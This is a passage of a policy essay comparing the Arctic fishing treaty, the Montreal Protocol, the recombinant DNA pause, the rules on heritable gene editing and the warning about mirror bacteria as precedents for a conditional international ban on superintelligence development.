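Each of these decisions needs consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any formal objection, so a single country can keep the area closed during the treaty's term. Governments make the decisions with advice from scientists, and the text gives no figure for how many fish or how much certainty would be enough. The parties have not answered the questions raised in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Science-Driven Treaty Could Prevent Harm to Central Arctic Ocean* (2019), an interview from before the treaty took effect: "When do we know that we have enough science? Who will decide?"

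A party can also avoid the consensus rule by letting its ships fish under the rules of an existing regional organisation. One such organisation, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, already covers part of the area, and neither the United States nor China belongs to it. As the treaty is worded, the commission's members could open their part of the ocean to fishing without asking the other parties, although nothing suggests that they plan to. In 2025 the Arctic parties told their chairperson to work out how to coordinate with the commission.

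### The science programme since 2022

Cooperation under the fishing agreement has survived the war in Ukraine. The Arctic Council, the main forum for the region, cut back its work sharply after Russia's invasion in 2022. Yet Russia and China both sent delegations to the agreement's first conference in Seoul that November, according to National Fisherman's *Arctic fisheries agreement holding under pressure*. Balton writes that the parties have met every year since and that Russian experts attended each time.

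The research has moved more slowly, although scientists had been meeting about Arctic fish stocks since 2011 to prepare for a treaty. The parties adopted an implementation plan for the joint programme in June 2024. The Arctic Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2025) describes two or three years of mapping to establish what lives there now, followed by monitoring to detect changes.

A year after adopting the plan, the parties acknowledged in CAOFA's *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025) that there was still "little to no mapping and monitoring" of the ecosystem. In the same report they praised very extensive progress in implementing the programme, but most of that progress seems to have consisted of work plans, standard methods and agreements on data. The head of the scientific group asked governments for more people and ships. The agreement has no research fleet of its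 own, so it depends on what countries are willing to contribute through their Arctic programmes.

The parties have also missed the treaty's deadline of 25 June 2024 for agreeing on rules for exploratory fishing, meaning small catches that test whether a commercial fishery could work. They postponed the decision to June 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *Nations Push Back the Timeline for Arctic Fishing Rules*, and missed that date too. WWF's *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean* noted that they still had no rules shortly before their June 2026 conference in Brussels. Nobody may fish even on this small scale until the rules exist, so the delay does not harm fish, but it holds back one source of the evidence that the parties would need before opening the area.

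The Arctic fishing treaty lets each party authorise its own exploratory fishing after notifying the others and giving them a chance to comment. In 2025 the parties were still debating how to review and approve these plans, and whether inspectors could board ships. *Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement meeting ends with step forward for conservation* (2024), from the conservation group Oceans North, argues for strong enforcement so that exploratory fishing serves only science. Without it, a government could run a commercial fishery and call it research, a concern similar to the one in the dispute over Japan's research whaling.

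They also disagree about which habitats need special protection. China argued in 2025 that sea ice and spawning grounds should not count as "vulnerable marine ecosystems", because other fisheries bodies do not class them that way. Other participants replied that the ice edge is distinctive to the Arctic and important for its wildlife. A broad definition could put much of the ocean off limits to fishing.

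The Arctic fishing agreement has not yet faced a serious test. Nobody has found a valuable fish stock in the area it covers, so no government has had to turn away its own fishing industry. Each country polices the ships that fly its flag, and no outside fleet has tried to fish there. The parties promise to deter ships from non-party countries by lawful means, which might prove difficult on the high seas. Britain has asked to join, but in 2025 the parties had not agreed on a procedure for admitting it. Their good record mostly shows that rivals can keep meeting and sharing science when a restriction requires them to give up little.

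### Opposite default rules

The Arctic ban runs for 16 years, until June 2037. After that it continues for five years at a time unless any party objects, either at the last meeting before the term ends or in writing at least six months before it ends.

| | Whaling moratorium | Central Arctic Ocean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| End date | None | June 2037, then every five years |
| If nobody acts | The ban continues | The ban continues |
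| Votes needed to allow catches during the ban | Three-quarters of those cast | Consensus of the parties |
| What one dissatisfied country can do | Leave, which frees only itself | Leave on six months' notice, or end the agreement for everyone when a term expires |

A minority of just over a quarter can keep the whaling ban in force indefinitely, whereas any one party to the Arctic agreement can end its fishing ban in 2037 without giving a scientific reason. A party that wanted to fish could block research and negotiations until then and object to an extension. The scientific test applies to opening the area early, but not to letting the ban expire.

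A country could also benefit from threatening to object, even if it never did so. As 2037 approaches, any party can demand fishing rights or looser rules in return for agreeing to an extension. Japan had no such leverage in the Whaling Commission. Once it had withdrawn its objection to the moratorium, it could persuade three-quarters of the voters, rely on research permits or leave.

The Arctic agreement's expiry date probably made it easier to sign. Countries with distant-water fleets could accept a long wait more readily than a ban that their rivals might prolong indefinitely, as had happened with whaling. The date also gives supporters of the ban a reason to produce good evidence before 2037, because they will need every party to accept an extension. Opponents of whaling have had no comparable reason to finish the inspection system, since catch limits have stayed at zero without it.

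After an objection in 2037, the parties would still have duties to cooperate and conserve fish under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and a 1995 agreement on fish stocks, and they have promised an orderly transition if a new fisheries organisation takes over. But those general duties do not ban fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. If one party objected and no new organisation was ready, ships could start fishing there before scientists had found out what the area could support.

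## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy ozone. Governments have followed scientific advice much more closely under it than in the Whaling Commission, whose members kept the catch limit at zero even after its scientists agreed unanimously on how to set a safe catch. Under the Protocol, expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. The parties can then change the limits for every member without new ratification, and have done so seven times.

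The ozone layer in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up to this layer, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

### Research first, then limits

In March 1985, before anyone had published clear measurements of serious damage, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its members agreed to share data and cooperate on research and monitoring, but they accepted no limits on any chemical. Finke explains that they left the limits to later protocols and committed mainly to research that would help them decide what to restrict.

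Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Researchers still disagreed about the cause in September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The aircraft measurements that tied the loss to chlorine came out just after the signing.

The signatories agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80% of those levels starting in 1993 and to 50% starting in 1998. The last cut would happen automatically unless the parties voted to cancel it, so governments that doubted the science could not stop it merely by withholding their consent. According to the original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), cancelling it required the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for two-thirds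 of all the parties' CFC consumption.

The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 tonne, a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8, and a tonne of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, as 10. A country can therefore decide which chemicals within a group to cut first.

The protocol could take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Enough states ratified in time. The rule ensured that the treaty would cover most consumption from the start. It named no countries, and none accounted for more than a third of consumption, so no single government could block the treaty, whereas each of 44 countries can block the nuclear test ban.

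If an AI treaty copied the protocol's rule for taking effect, and required ratification by eleven countries with two-thirds of computing power, it could take effect without China. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, so the United States and ten small countries could have met both conditions. An AI treaty would need a higher threshold, perhaps 90%, or would have to require ratification by both the United States and China.

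### How the parties change the limits

Changing a limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers is called an adjustment. It takes four steps:

1. Expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and costs. Hundreds of scientists contribute to the scientific report.
2. A party proposes new limits, and the treaty's secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
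3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote.
4. The UN Secretary-General notifies all the parties. The new limits are "binding on all Parties" and normally take effect six months after the notice, as the treaty article quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* provides.

NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, scheduled second drafts of the latest ozone report for January 2026 and outside review for April. A panel met in Geneva in July to review the executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The scientists describe how different policies would affect the ozone layer, and governments choose which to adopt. The UN's AI panel has a similar advisory role, but no treaty obliges governments to review AI limits when the panel reports.

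The parties changed the voting rule in 1990.

| Decision | Share of the parties voting | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the limits, 1987 rule | Two-thirds | They account for at least half of the parties' consumption |
| Adjusting the limits, rule agreed in 1990 | Two-thirds | A majority of the developing countries voting, and a majority of the others |

The 1987 rule gave developing countries little weight, because they used only a small share of the world's CFCs. It would also have made less sense as consumption approached zero. If all 198 parties voted under the current rule, an adjustment would need 132 votes, including a majority of the roughly 50 industrialised countries. About 25 of those countries could therefore block it. In practice, the parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government that holds out knows that the others could outvote it.

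A party that dislikes an adjustment cannot exempt itself the way Norway did from the whaling moratorium. Its only option is to leave the treaty, which it can do on a year's notice once it has been bound by the limits for four years. It does not have to cite extraordinary events, yet Finke notes that no party has ever withdrawn.

### From the first assessment to a binding phase-out

The first panels reported in 1989. By then scientists had established that chlorine from CFCs and bromine from halons caused the ozone hole. They also found that halving CFC use would not be enough, because the chemicals last for decades and chlorine would keep building up. The hole would close only if countries nearly eliminated these chemicals.

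*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which the parties adopted in London on 29 June, cites these assessments as its basis and replaces the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. It bound every party from 7 March 1991. In 1992, after further assessments, the parties moved the deadline to 1996. The table gives the limits for industrialised countries.

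| Year | 1987 text | After the 1990 adjustment | After the 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80% of 1986 consumption | 50% | 25% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Other adjustments were much smaller. In 1995, also on the basis of the assessments, the parties lowered one figure from 3.1 to 2.8 in the formula limiting HCFCs, a less harmful substitute for CFCs, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

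Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At the London meeting, the parties also agreed on an amendment covering more chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. It took effect in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustment. The latest amendment, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers HFCs, which replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Ten years later, 22 of the 198 parties have not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

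For AI, this difference would make the first list of restricted activities very important. If a treaty limited only training compute, the parties could quickly lower that limit by adjustment, but extending the treaty to automated AI research might take years and leave some countries out.

### Why countries joined

The protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs from non-parties. Later, the protocol also banned parties from exporting CFCs to non-parties and from importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. If a country stayed out to protect its industry, that industry would therefore lose many of its customers. Non-parties could be exempted from the bans if they showed they were following the limits, which allowed for places that could not join, such as Taiwan.

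The draft US–China AI agreement would deny chips to countries outside it, much as the protocol denied CFCs to countries outside it. The protocol's ban on importing non-members' products that contained CFCs suggests that members of an AI agreement could also refuse to buy AI services from companies that trained their models outside the agreement. This would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can inspect a refrigerator, but buyers cannot tell from a model's answers how much compute its developer used.

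Developing countries had contributed little to the problem and did not want to pay for more expensive refrigerators. The 1987 treaty let those using less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person each year delay the cuts by ten years. China and India still refused to join. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if other large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

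In November 2026, the parties agreed on a 2027–2029 budget of $695 million for the fund, almost half of it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. This is down from a record $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). It is also little more than half of the lowest estimate by the treaty's technical panel, which allAfrica put at $1.23 billion.

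Substitutes for CFCs made this much easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had worked on alternatives in the 1970s and resumed the research in 1986, when regulation looked likely. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel linked CFCs to ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Companies with substitutes to sell could profit from a ban, and electronics manufacturers found that they could clean circuit boards without CFCs. It is hard to know how far governments would have followed the scientists if there had been no substitute for CFCs in refrigeration.

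### Results so far

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Levels of these substances high above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to 1980 levels in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. American government scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s.

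Individual years can be misleading. The World Meteorological Organization's bulletin (WMO, 2026) reported that the peak mass of ozone missing over Antarctica in 2025 was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) attributed the next year's large hole to unusual winds. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. If the treaty had let countries resume making CFCs after one good year, they might have done so in 2025.

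One of the protocol's exemptions has also caused more harm than governments expected. The protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Governments assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would shrink, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found far higher emissions than this implied. These emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by seven years, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* (2026). An AI agreement that exempts apparently harmless uses, such as medical research, would also need to review those exemptions.

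### The CFC-11 emissions

Countries report their own production and trade, and the protocol has no international inspectors. But scientists can check the totals, because CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere and so can be measured by stations far from any factory.

Companies had used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam, and production was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration was falling too slowly. In the mid-2010s the air contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, and sunlight destroyed about 4 of these each year. The concentration was falling by only about 1 part per trillion a year, so new emissions must have been replacing the other 3, or nearly 70,000 tonnes a year.

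Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so some emissions were expected even if everyone followed the rules. But these leaks should decline, and emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade. Montzka's team concluded that someone had probably started making CFC-11 again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheap.

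In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world are out of range of monitoring stations. The Chinese government inspected foam factories and shut down illegal producers, while the other parties asked their expert panels for further analysis. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their 2008–2012 level.

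Independent measurements therefore exposed cheating that China's official reports had missed, and public evidence was enough to get a powerful country to act. But the *Nature* paper came about six years after the increase began. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but a secret AI project would have to be caught much sooner.

Governments have not fixed the gaps in monitoring. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how the stations would operate. The World Meteorological Organization warned in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) that the existing network is shrinking. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, also still do not match what countries report. The parties responded by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily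 and asking for more research.

### How much of this would work for AI

Adjustments would help with a problem in the draft US–China agreement, which would let either power veto a lower training limit. But four years between assessments would be far too long, because better algorithms quickly weaken a fixed limit. Finke also contrasts the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone with AI's rapid progress, and would therefore impose limits while governments were still working out when to relax them.

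The parties to the Montreal Protocol have mostly used science to tighten limits, whereas governments would use it to lift limits on AI under a scientific-consensus condition. If scientists in 1989 had exaggerated the danger, countries would have spent too much on replacing refrigerators, but governments might have no chance to correct the mistake if scientists wrongly declared superintelligence safe.

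The parties have loosened the restrictions in a few small ways. They allowed some countries to keep making CFCs for asthma inhalers after the phase-out, if the use was essential for health and no feasible alternative existed. Countries had to apply for specific amounts, experts reviewed the applications, and the exemptions ended as other inhalers became available. In 2018 the parties used an adjustment to permit a few more uses of HCFCs, such as in existing fire-protection equipment, without raising the overall limit. These cases suggest that governments can agree on narrow, temporary exceptions, but they are weak evidence that governments could agree to end a whole restriction.

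Scientists could also measure how much chlorine was in the air and how much ozone had disappeared, and compare both with their forecasts. Nobody can measure how close the world is to losing control of a superintelligence, because none exists yet.

The lack of a substitute for superintelligence may be an even bigger obstacle. People used CFCs to keep food cold, and another chemical could do the same. Even if specialised AI tools could replace superintelligence in most peaceful uses, they could not give a government the military advantage it might expect from building superintelligence first.

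## Heritable gene editing and mirror bacteria

Biologists have several times tried to hold back a line of research by agreement among themselves, without a treaty like the Montreal Protocol. In 1974 they paused some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In 2015 a small group set two conditions for editing the genes of future children, which are the closest precedent to the wording of the superintelligence statement. In 2024 another group warned against building bacteria out of mirror-image molecules.

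### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. The halt was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new DNA molecules from spreading.

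The pause lasted about seven months, and as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed in less than four days that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Nobody had shown that the hazards were small, but the 1974 wording allowed work to resume once scientists had agreed on how to contain them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the researchers it funded, and it later relaxed them as no harm appeared.

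Most of the participants were molecular biologists, and many wanted to do the experiments themselves. The organisers invited a few lawyers and some journalists, but nobody to represent the public, and they kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents examined it. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the halt ended after about seven months, roughly as long as the scientists' own deliberations had taken.

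### The two conditions of 2015

Doctors can now edit genes in a patient's blood or liver, and the patient's children don't inherit those changes. Changes to an embryo, egg or sperm can be passed to later generations, so scientists call this heritable or germline editing. By 2015 a tool called CRISPR had made heritable editing look feasible, and the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on it in Washington that December.

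The summit's 12-member organising committee set out its conclusions in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the committee, and Berg was a member. They wrote that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions held:

1. The safety and efficacy issues have been resolved, based on a proper weighing of risks, benefits and alternatives.
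2. There is "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

Regulators would also have to oversee any use, and the committee wanted the question revisited regularly. Laboratory research could continue, even on embryos, as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy.

The committee had no power to enforce any of this and acknowledged that each nation regulates activities on its own territory. It also did not speak for everyone at the summit. The organisers had not designed the meeting to produce a consensus among participants, according to *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American watchdog group that opposes heritable editing. The presidents of the academies thanked the committee for a "thoughtful concluding statement" and welcomed its call for more discussion, according to the Royal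 Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015), but this fell short of adopting the conditions.

The superintelligence statement calls for consensus among scientists, whereas the 2015 committee called for consensus across society and did not specify who should judge safety. The committee also wanted a separate consensus on each proposed application, so a country could accept editing to prevent a fatal childhood disease and still reject editing for height. Superintelligence would be harder to approve one use at a time, because a single system could be used for almost anything.

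The committee counted clinical trials as clinical use. Researchers can use animals and embryos to test whether an edit hits its target, but they can't learn how edited children fare until some are born. Dean Ball's objection to the superintelligence statement, that a prohibition may forbid the research needed to lift it, therefore applies here too. It applies less strongly because much useful research remained legal.

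### He Jiankui and the response

In February 2017 a report from the US academies concluded that trials of heritable editing "should be permitted" under strict limits, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"*. The limits included a compelling medical reason, no reasonable alternative and public input, but not societal consensus. Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who had served on the 2015 committee, asked in *Human Germline Genome Editing* (2017) how the academies had moved the practice from "irresponsible" to "permissible" in 14 months.

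A month after the report came out, He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, cited it in his application to a hospital's ethics reviewers. He told them that the US academies had "for the first time" approved the idea of editing embryos to treat serious disease, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*. The academies cannot approve experiments, and their report had warned that heritable editing was not ready to be tried in people.

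His project did not meet the report's conditions either. He tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make children resistant to HIV. The fathers had the virus, but clinics could already keep them from passing it on by washing the sperm, so a reasonable alternative existed. He mostly failed to make the intended change and left many cells unedited, according to Scientific American. The gene also affects vulnerability to flu and West Nile virus.

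News that gene-edited twin girls had been born broke in late November 2018, days before a second summit in Hong Kong. Several scientists had known or suspected beforehand. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene edited babies experiment* (2018), Matthew Porteus of Stanford, who sat on the summit's organising committee, learned from He Jiankui in February that a hospital ethics board had approved the project. William Hurlbut, also at Stanford, suspected a few weeks before the news broke that He Jiankui had tried to start a pregnancy, and says he admonished him. The 2015 statement did not require scientists to report such plans or name anyone to receive the reports.

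The summit's organisers called the procedure irresponsible, but the Chinese state had the power to punish it. Jon Cohen's *The untold story of the circle of trust* (2019) reports that a preliminary investigation found He had forged documents. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Chinese guidelines from 2003 had already forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos but carried little threat of punishment. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

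Since December 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves heritable editing. The bar is part of the annual budget, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee soon put it back. The bar has lasted for more than a decade, which suggests that a restriction with an expiry date can survive if it is popular and imposes little burden.

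Russia's government also intervened after the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to produce edited babies. The health ministry called clinical use "premature", according to the National Academies' *One year after Hong Kong summit developments in human genome editing*, and Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead.

### The argument over a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg and Baylis, called for a global moratorium in the journal *Nature*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* describes the terms. Countries would voluntarily agree to approve no clinical use of heritable gene editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, spent about two years on debate, justified the use and established broad societal consensus. The signatories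 opposed an international ban as "too rigid". They also asked scientists to pledge to report any unsanctioned work they learned about, which addressed scientists' silence before He's announcement.

Critics said the moratorium did not go far enough. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan said governments needed to attach substantial penalties to it. Hille Haker, an ethicist at Loyola University, objected that its outcome was announced in advance. The developmental biologist Stuart Newman argued that there was nothing to wait for, because nobody could ever engineer embryos predictably.

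The NIH backed an immediate moratorium, according to Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019). The American academies and the Royal Society shared the concerns but did not endorse the moratorium. Their presidents still wanted "broad societal consensus before making any decisions" in the Royal Society's *Statement on call for moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing* (2019), and pointed to a new international commission that would define specific criteria for trials.

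That commission reported in September 2020. It concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, which no one could yet do. In the first use it described, doctors might edit embryos only to prevent serious diseases caused by a single gene, for couples with little or no other chance of having a healthy, genetically related child. They would change the faulty gene only to a version already common in the population. An international scientific panel would assess the evidence, and each country would decide for itself whether to allow it, after extensive public dialogue.

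A third summit, in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable. Its organisers wanted, at a minimum, legal approval, rigorous oversight, and reasonable standards of safety and efficacy.

Three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human gene editing in May 2025. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes safeguards that include stronger legal bans and denying money, academic rewards and equipment to anyone who goes ahead. The call "has no legal force", as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. Many of the companies behind it develop gene therapies for patients who are already born. They have a commercial reason to fear a scandal over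 embryo editing, and possibly competition from it, though their safety argument does not depend on that.

It is unclear when their moratorium would end. In November 2025 the same organisations wanted the halt to last until there was safety evidence across several generations, and they asked for studies in monkeys first (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Macaques take roughly four years to reach breeding age, so three generations would probably take more than a decade. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* again argued for waiting "at least the next 10 years", which moves the earliest end date from 2035 to 2036.

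### What became of the consensus condition

| Statement | What it required of society |
|---|---|
| First summit, 2015 | Broad societal consensus on the proposed use |
| US academies' report, 2017 | Public input |
| Second summit, 2018 | "Attention to societal effects" |
| Moratorium call, 2019 | Broad societal consensus within the country concerned |
| Academies' reply, 2019 | Broad societal consensus before any decision |
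| International commission, 2020 | Extensive dialogue before a country decides |
| Third summit, 2023 | Legal approval, with public debate continuing |
| Industry groups, November 2025 | Robust governance, but no consensus |

The condition weakened even among people who had written it. Five of the 12 members of the 2015 committee also served on the 2018 one. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the later committee condemned He's work but also called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials and expected public acceptance to vary between jurisdictions. In May 2025, the industry groups cited the "absence of global ethical consensus" as a reason for their moratorium (ISCT, 2025), but six months later they left consensus out of the conditions for ending it.

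Nobody specified how to tell whether society had reached a consensus. The 2015 committee did not say which population had to agree, what share of it was enough, or how to ask them. *Human genome editing*, a paper on preventing rogue actors, argues that if consensus means general agreement by everyone on every issue, people may never reach it because of deep religious and philosophical differences. It recommends instead giving the public a chance to take part and be heard.

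Even listening to the public is hard to do well. Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues (2024) report in *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* that a Dutch project held 27 public dialogues on heritable editing between 2019 and 2021 and still missed some groups. People who join such events tend to be highly educated, affluent and trusting of science. The project's organisers now want participants to "agree and disagree more precisely" rather than reach unanimity or a majority. This could help a parliament decide, but it could never show that a condition for lifting restrictions had been met.

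Baylis defends the condition by treating consensus as a way of deciding together rather than a count of opinions. This view has some merit because, as Geuverink and colleagues observe, the call for consensus left room to ask whether anyone should edit embryos at all, while later reports mostly discuss how to do it acceptably. But if a process has no stated end, someone has to decide when it is finished. In this case small committees of experts decided, and they replaced consensus with dialogue without giving the public a say. A treaty could at least require governments to agree before anyone changed the condition.

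### The companies

At least two American startups, Cathy Tie's Origin Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco, hope to make embryo editing safe enough to use, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Origin tests its editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos, and Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift the bar on trials. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names a third company, Bootstrap Bio, and reports that Tie's previous venture, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March.

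They argue that some families have few good options. One couple who donated embryos to Origin and invested in it carry a mutation that causes bowel cancer. They have gone through several rounds of IVF to find an embryo without the mutation, and lost their only pregnancy from such an embryo. Preventive's co-founder has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for patients often cost millions. Newer tools are also more accurate than the one He used, but they are not yet reliable. According to a June 2026 *Chemical & Engineering News* headline listed by ISCT, one of them, base editing, fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others.

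These companies are a harder test of the professional norm than He Jiankui was. A profession can withhold grants, publication and respect from a university scientist, but a startup depends on investors and customers instead. R. Alta Charo, a law professor who sat on the 2018 committee, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest. So far the companies have said they want to persuade regulators, and national laws give them good reason to.

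### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Every known organism uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can already make some of the opposite versions, which are useful in drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

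In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should. The 38 scientists included some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Their argument has several steps:

- Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally alerts the immune system and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
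- Bacteria regularly slip through the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. It might not clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply in people, animals and plants.
- They could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, and viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them.
- Built-in safeguards could fail, and someone could remove them. No drug or resistant crop could protect whole ecosystems.

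The scientists also found little to gain, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.

They would change their minds if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers. They did not say what evidence would be compelling or who would decide, but researchers can test several of the steps above without building an organism, for example by studying immune reactions to individual mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues encourage such work. A ban on mirror bacteria therefore blocks less of the evidence that could justify lifting it than a ban on heritable editing does. Some uncertainty would remain because nobody has observed a whole mirror organism. British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect ordinary cells, according to the news site KZ24.

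The proposed restrictions cover steps well before the creation of mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues would forbid research aimed at creating the bacteria and prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of key ingredients. Work on individual mirror molecules and on most synthetic cells would continue. Restricting the earlier steps leaves a safety margin, as does the training limit in the draft US–China AI agreement.

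Scientists expect to have years before anyone can create mirror bacteria. Two of the *Science* authors give a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, although AI could shorten it. According to the KZ24 report, the World Health Organization puts the minimum at about a decade. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could spread among people or in the environment, with potentially catastrophic results. Scientists have held conferences on the subject in Paris, Manchester and, in September 2026, Singapore.

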